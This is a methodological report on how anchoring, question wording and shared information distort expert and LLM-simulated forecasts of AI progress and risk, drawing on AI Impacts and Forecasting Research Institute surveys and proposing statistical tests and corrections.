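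Panels of simulated experts, run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, repeated SaferAI's workshop. The GPT-5.1 panel's estimates differed from those of human Group A by 5.0 percentage points on average, and the Opus panel's by 12.8. The two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. The simulated experts all received the same 25 per cent baseline as the humans, so the closeness to Group A may partly reflect a shared starting point. An easy next step would be to test this with baselines of 10 and 40 per cent, since the GPT-5.1 run cost only $1.69.

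In the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz changed one input, the wording of the question. The briefing said that 30 per cent of victims pay a ransom and that those who pay give $550,000 on average. The original question did not specify whether it meant the average among victims who pay or among all victims, which would be about $165,000. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from the lower figure, and the two panels' median first estimates at the lowest level of AI capability were $180,000 and $175,000. When the question specified victims who pay, both medians rose to $575,000.

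Lorenz and Fritz call this anchoring, but in this report's terms it is mostly an effect of question wording, because $165,000 was a correct starting point for the question as the models understood it. Their records also contain a clear case of herding. One simulated expert running on Opus began at $575,000, learned that the panel's average was $254,000, and lowered its estimate to $275,000, noting that it had been "an outlier on the high side". It had been the only member of its panel to read the question as intended. The corresponding member of the GPT-5.1 panel kept its estimate and correctly guessed why the others were lower.

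The Opus panel's written reasons contained sensible remarks about modest increases but never mentioned the $165,000 figure behind them. That figure appeared only in the models' longer reasoning traces, which a human panel doesn't have.

Evidence can be hard to separate from anchoring, even with full control of the inputs. In another rerun, Lorenz and Fritz added recent measurements to the briefing from a 2019 study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. GPT-5.1's median forecasts fell by 11 to 28 per cent. The new measurements were informative, but they were also very small, at 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres for each ice sheet, so they may have acted as anchors too. A further run with equally small but irrelevant numbers would show how much of the fall came from the evidence.

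Agreement within these panels means little. In the ransomware study, estimates from simulated experts on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and by 0.5 after feedback. When the same character ran on two different models, its estimates differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 after feedback. A panel of five characters on one model is therefore much closer to one expert than to five. SaferAI likewise found less variation among its simulated experts than among the human ones.

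None of these results gives an anchor weight for human experts. The human panel in the ransomware study answered for victims who pay from the start, so the panel as a whole wasn't misled by the wording that misled most of the models. Models also differ greatly from one another, as Jhang's results for random anchors showed. Models are more useful for testing a questionnaire before experts see it. If changing one figure in the briefing greatly changes a model panel's estimates, that figure belongs on the list of candidate reference values, and the analyst can test it on people.

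## The tests applied to large surveys of AI forecasts

With hundreds of respondents, an organiser can randomly give people different forms of a question and measure the effect precisely. The research group AI Impacts does this in its surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues, which it ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost identical questions. In 2023, 1,714 people forecast when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and each saw one of two forms of the question. If two halves of that sample gave dates as varied as those in the survey, and one half's median date was twice as far away as the other's, the difference would be about 13 times its standard error. With two groups of five people, it would be roughly equal to its standard error.

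AI Impacts published its newest survey, the fourth, in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives the main figures. The researchers wrote to 19,874 addresses and analysed answers from 1,580 respondents. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do all tasks by 2042 and all occupations by 2098. In the 2023 survey these dates were 2047 and 2116. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts recruits.

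### Dates at a probability, or probabilities by a date

Half the respondents gave the number of years until the chance of the event reached 10, 50 and 90 per cent, which we call the date form. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years, which we call the probability form. For most other milestones, the last period was 50 years. Each person kept the same form throughout the survey.

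Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, fitted a curve to each person's three answers in the 2023 survey and averaged the curves. The chance of machines doing all tasks reached 50 per cent in 2040 in the date form and in 2057 in the probability form. The two earlier surveys had shown a gap in the same direction. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight and published a combined date of 2047.

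*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that the gap was already present in the respondents' raw answers, before any curves were fitted to them, so curve-fitting did not create it.

| Form of the question | First answer (median) | Second answer (median) | Third answer (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date form | 10% chance after 5 years | 50% chance after 20 years | 90% chance after 50 years |
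| Probability form | 10% chance within 10 years | 30% chance within 20 years | 50% chance within 40 years |

These medians are directly comparable. If half the people in a group think the chance reaches 50 per cent within 20 years, half should give at least 50 per cent when asked about 20 years. The median probability should therefore be 50 per cent, but it was 30 per cent.

Adamczewski also tested whether the type of curve fitted to each person's answers affected the combined forecast. The original type has too few adjustable parameters to pass through three arbitrary points, and it fits more than 15 per cent of the responses very badly. One respondent gave a 90 per cent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98 per cent. Using curves that match all three answers exactly, however, left the combined forecast almost unchanged. Combining the individual forecasts by the median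 instead of the mean made a larger difference, but that choice cannot explain a gap between two sets of medians.

The gap also appears for a more ordinary milestone, the automation of retail sales work. About 85 per cent of people who answered in the date form thought the chance of automation would reach 50 per cent within 20 years. In the probability form, the median answer for 20 years was exactly 50 per cent, so only about half the respondents thought automation was that likely by then.

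The gap between the two forms of question isn't always this large. For the automation of all occupations, the median date for a 10 per cent chance was 40 years away, and the median probability within 50 years was also 10 per cent. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) also used both forms. AI researchers' median probability that AI systems would have subjective experience was 1 per cent for 2024 and 25 per cent for 2034, which implies 10 per cent between 2028 and 2031, depending on how one fills in the years between. Their median date for a 10 per cent chance was 2030, so there is no visible gap at that point.

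### What might cause the gap

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the weaknesses of expert surveys. The term "framing effect" only names the pattern, which several mechanisms could produce. Different interpretations of the event are an unlikely cause, because both halves saw the same definition.

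Partition dependence, the tendency to give each listed outcome an equal probability, doesn't explain the results either. A question about whether something will happen within 20 years has two possible answers, so this bias would pull estimates towards 50 per cent. Answers to the date form suggest that the median respondent already believes the probability at that point is 50 per cent, so the bias would leave the estimate unchanged, but the actual answer was 30 per cent.

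Anchoring on one's own previous answer fits better. Someone who has just put the 10 per cent date 5 years away may not move far enough out for the 50 per cent date, which makes the later dates too early. Someone who has just given a 10 per cent chance within 10 years may not raise it enough for 20 and 40 years, which makes the implied dates too late. If people answered in the order shown in the table, this would produce a gap between the two forms in the observed direction. But the first answers, 5 years and 10 years for the same 10 per cent chance, already differ by a factor of two, and no earlier answer to the same question could have influenced them, so this kind of anchoring can explain at most part of the gap.

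People who think the event will never happen are another possible cause. They can write 0 in the probability form, but the date form asks for a number of years. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* suggests that the lack of a "never" option in its own survey may have made the dates earlier. Some of AI Impacts' respondents wrote enormous numbers, so the *mean* date for a 90 per cent chance of machines doing all tasks was about 457,000 years away. Such answers do not distort a median. Sceptics who left the question blank would bias it, but according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* about survey methods, at least 90 per cent of those who saw any normal question answered it. If the missing 10 per cent would all have given late dates, the median for a 50 per cent chance would rise only from 20 years to about 23. Sceptics who wrote a moderate date to be helpful could bias the median more, and adding a "never"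 box would show how many there are.

The years printed in the probability form may also act as reference values. A respondent who sees 10, 20 and 40 years could take the list as a hint about when the event might plausibly happen, and save some probability for the last period. AI Impacts could test this by asking half of that group about 10, 20 and 40 years and the other half about 20, 40 and 80. Both halves would then answer for 20 and 40 years. If the answers for 40 years were clearly lower when 80 was also on the list, the list itself would be moving the estimates. (A similar test for the date form would ask some people for the 50 per cent date first.)

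Outcomes could eventually show which form is more accurate. The 2023 survey also covered 39 narrower tasks, with around 250 estimates per task, about 125 in each form. Respondents expected machines to manage most of these tasks within ten years, and an analyst can compare both forms with what has happened since. But if AI progressed faster than nearly everyone expected, the date form will look better because its dates are earlier. The comparison therefore needs to include years when progress was slower than expected, and the 2016 survey helps because most of its task questions were the same.

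### All tasks and all occupations

The same surveys show a second, larger gap, between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for occupations. Some respondents forecast when machines would be able to do every task, and a different random group forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues point out that an occupation is made up of tasks, or is itself a complex task, so machines that could do all tasks should be able to do all occupations, or nearly so. Yet the combined 2023 forecasts were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

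Curve-fitting can't explain this gap either. In the date form, the median time to a 50 per cent chance was 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations. In the probability form, the median chance within 20 years was 30 per cent for tasks and 2 per cent for occupations.

The gap between the tasks date and the occupations date has shrunk from 104 years in the 2022 survey to 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024, but only because both dates have moved closer. Measured from the year of each survey, the occupations date was 3.7 times as far away as the tasks date in 2022, 3.9 times in 2023 and 4.1 times in 2024. The steady ratio suggests that the gap comes from the questions rather than from the news in a particular year.

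Anchoring is one possible explanation for why respondents gave later dates for automating all occupations than for all tasks. Before the occupations question, they forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. They had four dates of their own and a hard case in mind when they answered. No such questions preceded the tasks question. However, the later forecast may be better if the hard cases reminded respondents of real obstacles, and in that case the tasks forecast needs correcting.

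The wording also differed, in that only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues suggest that some people may have read "automatable" as meaning that employers would actually adopt the machines, although the question says otherwise. They also suggest that some may have thought of physical work only when they were asked about occupations. The occupations that respondents named as among the last to be automated give little support to this second suggestion. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77 and healthcare with 56.

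Adamczewski's plots give some support to the idea that respondents interpreted the question differently. For 2080 and 2100, the respondents' fitted probabilities for all occupations form one large cluster near zero and another near 100 per cent. If a single reference value had influenced everyone, their dates would tend to form one cluster. Two clusters might appear if some respondents were thinking about whether the machines would be feasible and others about a world without jobs, but firm, differing views about the same event would also produce them.

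AI Impacts could separate these causes by independently varying whether the question says tasks or occupations, whether it includes the instruction about disruption, and whether the specific occupations come first. That makes eight versions, so with 1,580 respondents, each version would get about 200 people. Every version counts towards all three comparisons, so the effect of each change could still be measured by comparing 790 people with the other 790.

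### Earlier results as reference values

The survey's own results may now belong on the list of reference values that an analyst draws up before an elicitation. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven gave at least one of the two main dates, and six of those gave only the date for tasks, 2047. People who have read about the survey are therefore much more likely to remember 2047 than 2116. AI Impacts also links to earlier surveys in its invitations, so some respondents may have looked at the old figures just before answering.

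The evidence for a strong anchoring effect is weak. The 2022 survey's combined forecast for all tasks was about 2060, and the next year's forecast was 13 years sooner. Respondents who stayed near the published date would not have produced such a large change, although the change might have been larger if they had not seen that date. AI Impacts could test for anchoring with little extra work by leaving the link out of a random half of the invitations. If people who received the link gave dates closer to the previous result, the published figure would be influencing the new one. AI Impacts would also need to check that the link did not change who took part.

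Respondents' impressions of what other researchers think could have a similar influence. The 2023 survey asked 671 people how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would be able to do all tasks, and 44 per cent said "not much". Opinion was far more divided than this suggests. In the probability form, 15 per cent of respondents gave at most a 10 per cent chance within 40 years, while another 15 per cent gave 95 per cent or more.

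### Percentages and odds

In a survey of the public for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, estimates of the risk of human extinction by 2100 depended heavily on the form of the question. The median was 5 per cent when people gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they gave odds next to examples of rare events. The first figure is 750,000 times the second, a difference of 13.6 in log-odds. The difference between the doctors who saw high and low anchors was about 1.3.

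The odds group's question changed both the examples and the answer format. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, these respondents read examples such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then filled in a number after "1 in". The examples may have anchored them, but the format may also have mattered, because it makes a tiny probability as easy to write as a large one, whereas entering 1 in 15 million as a percentage requires typing 0.0000067.

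The lightning figure can't explain the whole difference by itself, because under the anchor-weight model an estimate can move to a reference value but not beyond it. That figure is −12.6 in log-odds, and the median answer moved from −2.9 to −16.5. Either rarer examples had more influence, or the format also affected the answers, or people reasoned from the example ("surely much less likely than lightning") instead of drifting towards it.

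Randomly assigning respondents to four groups would separate the two changes. Two groups would answer in percentages and two in odds, and one group in each pair would see the rare events. The figures below are invented, except for the two medians from the survey.

| Answer format | No examples | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 5% | 1% |
| Odds | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 15 million |

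In this case, the examples alone lower the answer by about 1.7 in log-odds and the odds format alone lowers it by 4.0, but both together lower it by 13.6. The examples would matter mainly when the format makes it easy to write very small numbers. The original two groups aren't enough to identify the cause, because other results in the two empty cells would point to other causes.

Any effect of the examples wouldn't all be due to anchoring, because people also learn from them how small a probability can be. To separate the two effects, the organiser could give one group true examples with probabilities around 1 in 300 and another group true examples around 1 in 300,000. These probabilities are 6.9 apart in log-odds, so a difference of 2.8 between the groups' median estimates, also in log-odds, would imply an anchor weight of about 0.4. A third group could see examples spread evenly from 1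 in 2 to 1 in 100 million, to learn the scale without being steered towards one part of it.

### Are experts' risk figures artefacts too?

Critics have argued that experts' estimates of the risk from AI may depend on the percentage format in the same way. The 2023 AI Impacts survey asked for the chance that AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 per cent, the same figure that the public gave for extinction from all causes. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also objects to the question's framing. In response to the comparison with the public survey, an employee of the Forecasting Research Institute said that experts are probably less affected by the format.

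That is plausible for people who work with small probabilities every day. But knowing about AI is a different skill, and the doctors in the blood-clot experiment showed anchoring despite their professional experience.

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, gives several reasons in the *FAQ* for thinking that respondents who answer 5 per cent mean roughly that. Someone who believed the chance was 0.0001 per cent but felt obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave much higher answers, and it would be strange if all of them were trying to express a tiny number. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 survey 51 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. People who had thought a lot about the effects of very capable AI also gave similar or somewhat higher figures than people who had thought little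 about them.

The first two arguments work well against rounding, but are less convincing against the idea that people have only a vague sense that the risk is small but real, and pick a familiar number to express it. On a percentage scale, 5 and 10 are the obvious choices, but people giving odds might express the same feeling as 1 in 1,000. The third argument has a different weakness, because people who have thought a lot about the subject have also seen more published estimates. But the median was 5 per cent even among those who had thought about it little or very little, and it was already 5 per cent in 2016, before this series of surveys had any results to publish.

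The different versions of the survey question suggest that many answers are imprecise. One version asked about extinction or loss of power at any time, another only about the next 100 years, and a third only about cases caused by human inability to control AI. Neither narrower outcome can be more likely than the general one, but in 2023 the median answer was 5 per cent for the general version and 10 per cent for one of the narrower versions. Respondents were assigned to the versions at random, so differences between the groups are an unlikely explanation.

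Rounding makes that difference look larger than it is. When most people answer 5 or 10, a small change in opinion can move the median from one to the other. Rounding also exaggerates the rise in the median for the general question from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent in 2024. In 2023, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent, depending on the question. In 2024, 51 per cent did, with the three versions combined. Concern may have grown, but these figures don't show that it doubled.

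As of October 2025, Grace knew of only one observation of the percentage-versus-odds effect. She adds that even if the effect were common among highly numerate people, it would be unclear which answers were more reliable. Both points are fair, and the first is a reason to run the four-group design on AI researchers. A total of 1,489 people answered some version of the extinction question in 2024, enough for about 370 in each group. With groups of that size, the test would probably detect an effect even a tenth as large as the public's.

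### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly collects forecasts from experts and compares them with those of superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts' individual uncertainty and their disagreement each account for roughly half of the total variation in their forecasts. On average, then, two experts differ about as much as we would expect from their individual uncertainty if their errors were independent. The stock analysts' errors, by contrast, were ten times their disagreement. The panel's result is some evidence against strong anchoring overall, but an average can hide one or two questions on which everyone started from the same number.

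One much-quoted question described three scenarios for AI progress. Experts gave 23 per cent to the rapid scenario, 28 per cent to the slow one and the remaining 49 per cent to the one in between. A pull towards equal thirds could have changed these figures even though they are unequal. If the weight on the equal share were 0.3, as in the earlier example, the underlying belief in the rapid scenario would be (0.23 − 0.10)/0.70, or about 19 per cent. The same experts would then give the rapid scenario 28 per cent if the only options were "rapid" and "not rapid", and about 21 per cent if the slow scenario were split in two. Such a fall would be a clear sign of partition dependence.

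Three ordered options can also lead people to favour the middle one, whatever it describes. The organisers could test for this by giving half the panel a fourth scenario, faster than "rapid", so that "rapid" is no longer at the end of the list.

Critics objected to the wording of this question, and it was later revised. Revisions are often necessary, but they make it harder to follow a panel over time, because a change in the answers could come from the new wording or from new evidence. The organisers can measure how much of the change comes from the wording if they keep the old version for a random part of the panel for one more round.

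### Three groups and one baseline

In spring 2026 the Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public to forecast METR's time horizon, measured at an 80 per cent success rate instead of 50. The baseline was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which the Institute published in June 2026, gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

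The public came surprisingly close to the specialists on such a technical measure. On another of the panel's questions, about the share of American working hours that generative AI will assist by 2030, the experts' median was 18 per cent and the public's was 10, according to Portfolio. The 1.5-hour baseline printed beside the technical question may be one reason the two groups were closer there. Most members of the public would have little else to go on, and their median is exactly double the baseline, as we would expect if people assumed the figure would grow and chose the simplest multiple.

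For the experts, the same baseline is strong evidence, and they also know the trend. Starting from the baseline was reasonable unless they then adjusted too little. Applying the anchor-weight model to the logarithm of the hours shows how much too small an adjustment could matter. With a weight of 0.5 on the baseline, a reported median of 3.4 hours would correspond to a private median of 3.4²/1.5, or 7.7 hours, and the public's reported 3 hours would correspond to a private median of 6 hours. The three medians alone don't determine the weight.

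The trend gives a rough check on the experts' median, which is 1.2 doublings above the baseline. That much growth takes a little under five months if the doubling time is four months, and a little over eight if it is seven. If the deadline was much further away than that, the experts were forecasting a slowdown and should be able to say why. If they don't mention a slowdown in their written reasons, that would suggest they stayed too close to 1.5 hours.

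If METR publishes a new measurement halfway through a survey, later respondents have a different starting point, even if the questionnaire still shows the old measurement. The organisers should therefore record the date of each answer and compare early answers with late ones.

A randomised test could use only true numbers. Everyone would see the same table of past measurements, but a computer would choose whether to repeat the figure for the latest model or for one from a year earlier beside the answer box. Both groups would have the same evidence, so any difference between their median forecasts would be anchoring on the repeated figure. Another version would ask half the respondents by what factor the horizon will grow and the other half how many hours long it will be.

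The panel's greatest advantage is that it keeps asking questions whose answers will become known. Once enough of them have resolved, the Institute can apply Campbell and Sharpe's regression, with the current value of each quantity as the anchor. If forecasters give the anchor a weight of 0.5, outcomes should on average exceed the forecasts by as much as the forecasts exceeded the anchors. A few years of unexpectedly fast progress would produce the same pattern without any anchoring, so the test needs questions on many subjects, including some where progress was slower than the panel expected.

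### Do forecasts cluster 15 to 25 years ahead?

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied a collection of published predictions about AI and claimed that the predicted dates tend to fall 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. If so, the forecasters' shared anchor may be a number of years from the present rather than a particular date. A forecast of twenty years is near enough to interest an audience, but nobody is likely to check it for a long time.

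AI Impacts later checked that analysis, but its own surveys allow a more direct test because it asked researchers the same question in different years. If researchers always say "about twenty years", the forecast date should move one year later for every year that passes, but it moved earlier.

| Survey | Date for a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
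| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The 2023 and 2024 forecasts are inside the 15-to-25-year window, but the earlier ones are far outside it, and the distance to the forecast date more than halved in eight years. In 2024, the forecast date for all occupations was still 74 years away. These combined forecasts therefore don't stay a fixed twenty years ahead.

Individual answers may still cluster. In the date form of the 2023 survey, the median time to an even chance of machines doing all tasks was exactly 20 years. That alone is weak evidence of clustering, because 20 is a round number. About 23 per cent of answers would also fall between 15 and 25 years by chance if they followed a smooth bell curve on a log scale, with the survey's median and spread.

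Asking for a calendar year instead of a number of years would separate rounding from a real preference for a distance of about twenty years. In a 2027 survey, people who favour round numbers would move from "20 years" to 2045 or 2050, which are 18 and 23 years away. In 2031 those years would be only 14 and 19 years away, so people who really prefer about twenty years would have to stop answering 2045.

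## Correcting and reporting an anchored panel's estimates

If tests point to anchoring, the analyst can, in order of preference, ask the panel again without the reference value, ask new people, correct the estimates by calculation, or publish them with less confidence. New answers are better than corrected ones because a correction depends on an anchor weight that the analyst seldom knows well.

### Asking again, or asking other people

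Asking the same panel again works best when the analyst supplied the anchor, for example through a slider's starting position or a worked example in the briefing. The random anchors in the recession experiment still affected estimates after almost two weeks, so the analyst should remove the anchor, wait longer than that, and then repeat the question, preferably in another form.

None of this helps much when panel members have known a published figure for a year. The analyst then needs specialists who have not seen the figure, and can give them the report's evidence with the figure removed. These specialists can be hard to find, and they may differ from the panel in other ways. The analyst can check for such differences by asking them the companion questions and comparing their reasons with the panel's.

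### Removing the reference value by calculation

If nobody else is available, the analyst can rearrange the anchor-weight model to recover the private estimate. Ignoring noise, and with everything in log-odds,

private estimate = (reported estimate − *w* × reference value) / (1 − *w*).

Suppose a panel reports 35 per cent after reading a forecast of 30 per cent. The private estimate is about 36 per cent if *w* is 0.2, 38.5 per cent if *w* is 0.4, and 43 per cent if *w* is 0.6.

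The corrected estimate depends much more on *w* when the panel's answer is further from the reference value. For the ten experts who reported a median of 20 per cent after reading a forecast of 10 per cent, the test with one random anchor per member gave a confidence interval for *w* of 0.05 to 0.73. This puts their private median between 21 and 69 per cent. With six questions per member and an estimate for *w* of 0.40 ± 0.12, the range narrows to between 26 and 38 per cent. This range still understates the uncertainty, because members may give a published forecast a different weight from a random number.

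The formula also removes any influence that the reference value should have had. If the published 30 per cent should have had a weight of 0.2, the analyst can restore that weight, which lowers the estimate from 38.5 per cent to about 37. Readers who plan to consider the published forecast separately should use 38.5 per cent, or they will count the forecast twice.

Dividing by 1 − *w* magnifies noise along with everything else. At *w* = 0.4, an error of 0.3 in the reported log-odds becomes 0.5, and at *w* = 0.6 it becomes 0.75. A correction can therefore do more harm than good. Let *e* be the standard error of the panel's average and *D* the gap between that average and the reference value. Leaving the average alone leaves a bias of *wD*/(1 − *w*), while correcting it removes the bias but raises the standard error to *e*/(1 − *w*). Comparing the expected squared errors shows that the correction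 helps only if

*D* > *e*√[(2 − *w*)/*w*].

For the correction to be worthwhile, the gap must be at least three standard errors if *w* is 0.2, two if it is 0.4 and about one and a half if it is 0.6. For ten members with a spread of 0.4, the standard error is 0.13. The gap between 35 and 30 per cent is 0.23, or 1.8 standard errors, so at *w* = 0.4 the analyst would do slightly better not to correct the 35, even if *w* were known exactly. The gap between 20 and 10 per cent is more than six standard errors, so the correction is worthwhile in that case if the estimate of *w* is reasonably good.

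Correcting the panel's average is safer than correcting each member's answer. Suppose everyone privately believes 30 per cent, but half the panel copies a published 10 per cent and the other half ignores it. The average weight on the published figure is 0.5, and correcting the average log-odds with that weight recovers the 30 per cent. Applying the same correction to each answer leaves the copied answers at 10 per cent and moves the others from 30 to 62 per cent.

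Past forecasts would provide a better basis for correction. Falconer and colleagues describe using a statistical model to compare an expert's earlier estimates with the true values, then adjusting new estimates based on the result. This method requires a record of resolved forecasts, which experts on unprecedented events rarely have.

### How many experts the panel is worth

Anchoring also gives the members a shared error, so the panel carries less information than its size suggests. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, all *n* experts have errors of the same variance, σ², and every pair of errors has the same correlation, ρ. The error of their average then has a variance of

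σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*].

The average of *m* independent experts would have an error variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the earlier formula for the effective number of experts,

*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

| Correlation between errors | 5 experts | 10 experts | 20 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |
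| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

A panel whose experts have correlation ρ is worth at most 1/ρ independent experts, so at a correlation of 0.5 no panel is worth more than two. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, report that under Clemen and Winkler's formula one more correlated expert usually adds "very little".

The anchor-weight model shows how much correlation a reference value can create between experts' errors. As in the earlier example, let the typical error be 0.8 for an expert's private estimate and 1.6 for the published forecast, and assume that all these errors are independent. If every expert gives the forecast a weight of 0.4, the private part of each error has a variance of (0.6 × 0.8)², or 0.23, and the shared part has a variance of (0.4 × 1.6)², or 0.41. The correlation is 0.41/0.64 = 0.64, so ten experts count as about 1.5 independent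 ones. Each expert's typical error is still 0.8, so a check on individual accuracy would not reveal the problem.

This is the main reason to recruit new specialists rather than correct the anchored estimates. Five equally accurate specialists who have never seen the forecast would count as five separate estimates if their errors were independent. Even with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, they would count as 2.3.

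### Why averaging leaves the shared error

Averaging works because one expert's overestimate cancels another's underestimate, but it can't remove an error that all members share. If the published forecast is too low by 1.0 in log-odds and everyone gives it a weight of 0.4, the average will be too low by 0.4, regardless of the panel's size. Peker (2022), in *Extracting the collective wisdom in probabilistic judgments*, proves the same for shared information in general, since each additional expert brings the same evidence into the average again.

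The problem arises even when nobody has anchored. In the example above, the justified weight on the forecast is 0.2. Giving the forecast this weight reduces each expert's typical error from 0.80 to 0.72, but raises the typical error of the ten-person average from 0.25 to 0.38. The average would have been more accurate if the experts had all ignored the forecast and the analyst had added it once at the end.

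Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, shows that for a family of scoring rules, the average forecast beats the members' average score by exactly the amount of their disagreement. One of these rules is the Brier score, which for a single event can be written as the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). The gain from averaging is then the variance of the members' probabilities. Averaging made almost no difference for the panel whose answers clustered around a published 30 per cent. The gain was only 0.0019, whereas the panel's average of 31 per cent would score about 0.10 if the event did not happen and 0.48 if it did.

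### Pushing the average towards 0 or 1

Some aggregation methods deliberately make the average more extreme, which is called extremizing. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use the formula

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ),

which multiplies the log-odds by *k*. With *k* = 2.5, an average of 35 per cent becomes 18.

One of their reasons is that careful forecasters keep their estimates moderate because they know they lack some of the evidence. If several forecasters each say 60 per cent based on different evidence, somebody who knew all of it could be much more confident. The argument fails if the forecasters all have the same evidence.

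Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, give the example of a basket that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it, and it lands heads. Heads is twice as likely with the two-headed coin, so the odds that the drawn coin is two-headed go from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of 2/3. If two forecasters both say 2/3 after seeing the same flip, the right combined answer is still 2/3. If they saw different flips of that coin, the odds double twice, to 4:1, and the right answer is 4/5. The forecasts are identical in both cases, so the analyst can choose between 2/3 and 4/5 only by finding out whether the forecasters saw the same flip.

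*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) draws on this line of work to recommend little extremizing for a team that works closely together and a lot for forecasts from widely different sources. An anchored panel is more like the close team. In the 35 per cent example, extremizing would also move the estimate the wrong way, down to 18 per cent, when the private estimate is probably above 35. Baron and colleagues found cases where the best *k* was below 1, presumably because the forecasts were already too extreme.

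### Asking members to predict one another

Another approach uses one extra question to separate shared from private information. Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, ask each person for an estimate and for a guess at the average of everyone else's estimates. A member with private reasons to go above the published 30 per cent knows that the others have read the same report but may not share those reasons, and so expects their average to be closer to 30. The gap between people's own estimates and their guesses about others therefore shows which way their private information moves them from the shared figure.

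Palley and Soll's method, called pivoting, moves the average of members' own estimates further away from the average of their guesses about others' estimates. If these averages are 35 and 33 per cent, the "minimal pivot" adds the 2-point gap once, giving 37 per cent. The ideal multiple of the gap depends on how many members have private information and how much weight they give it, and the analyst knows neither. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, therefore proposes adding the gap twice, which gives 39 per cent. In Rilling's model, two is the largest multiple that never gives a large crowd a higher expected squared error than the simple average would.

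In large groups, pivoting has produced useful but fairly small improvements in accuracy. Rilling applied both versions to twelve existing data sets of 46 to 165 people each, on subjects such as grocery prices, basketball results and trivia. The double pivot was more accurate than the simple average in all twelve, and the difference was statistically significant in ten, though at a lenient 10 per cent level. When people estimated the calories in pictures of food, the typical error was 419 for the simple average, 399 for the minimal pivot and 382 for the double pivot.

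When Rilling drew smaller crowds from the same data, the double pivot did poorly with about five people. Ten may not be enough either. Suppose members' own estimates have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, their guesses about others' estimates have one of 6, and the two correlate at 0.5. With ten members, the standard error is then 2.5 points for the simple average, 4.4 for the minimal pivot and 6.6 for the double pivot. An adjustment of 2 or 4 points would be too small to distinguish from that noise.

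Pivoting also cannot correct the estimates if all members have accepted the published figure. They will expect the others to have done the same, so there will be no gap between their own estimates and their predictions of the others' estimates. Palley and Soll also found, in an experiment with biased coins, that the minimal pivot helped most when the true chance of heads was near 50 per cent and less when it was near 0 or 100. Panels often deal with unlikely events, where the pivot would help least.

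Related methods have similar limits. Peker's algorithm uses the same two questions to choose one member's estimate as the final answer, but it works best with more than 30 people who disagree widely. An anchored panel is usually smaller and in closer agreement. In *Incentives for self-extremized expert judgments to alleviate the shared-information problem*, Peker (2022) instead rewards people for the accuracy of the group's average. In the experiments, better-informed participants responded by giving more weight to their private evidence, even in small groups. However, their answers were then no longer the honest individual estimates that the tests for anchoring need.

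The extra question takes a minute, so it is worth asking a panel of ten. Members should answer it right after giving their first private estimate, before they see anyone else's answers. The analyst can report the gap as a clue to how much the members rely on shared information, but should not replace the average with a pivoted one.

### What to publish

If the analyst can't get new answers or reliably correct the existing ones, they should publish the estimates with less confidence, giving the corrected average for a range of plausible weights and stating how few independent experts the panel may be equivalent to. A summary such as "Ten experts agree on about 35 per cent" would mislead readers even if every number in the report were correct.

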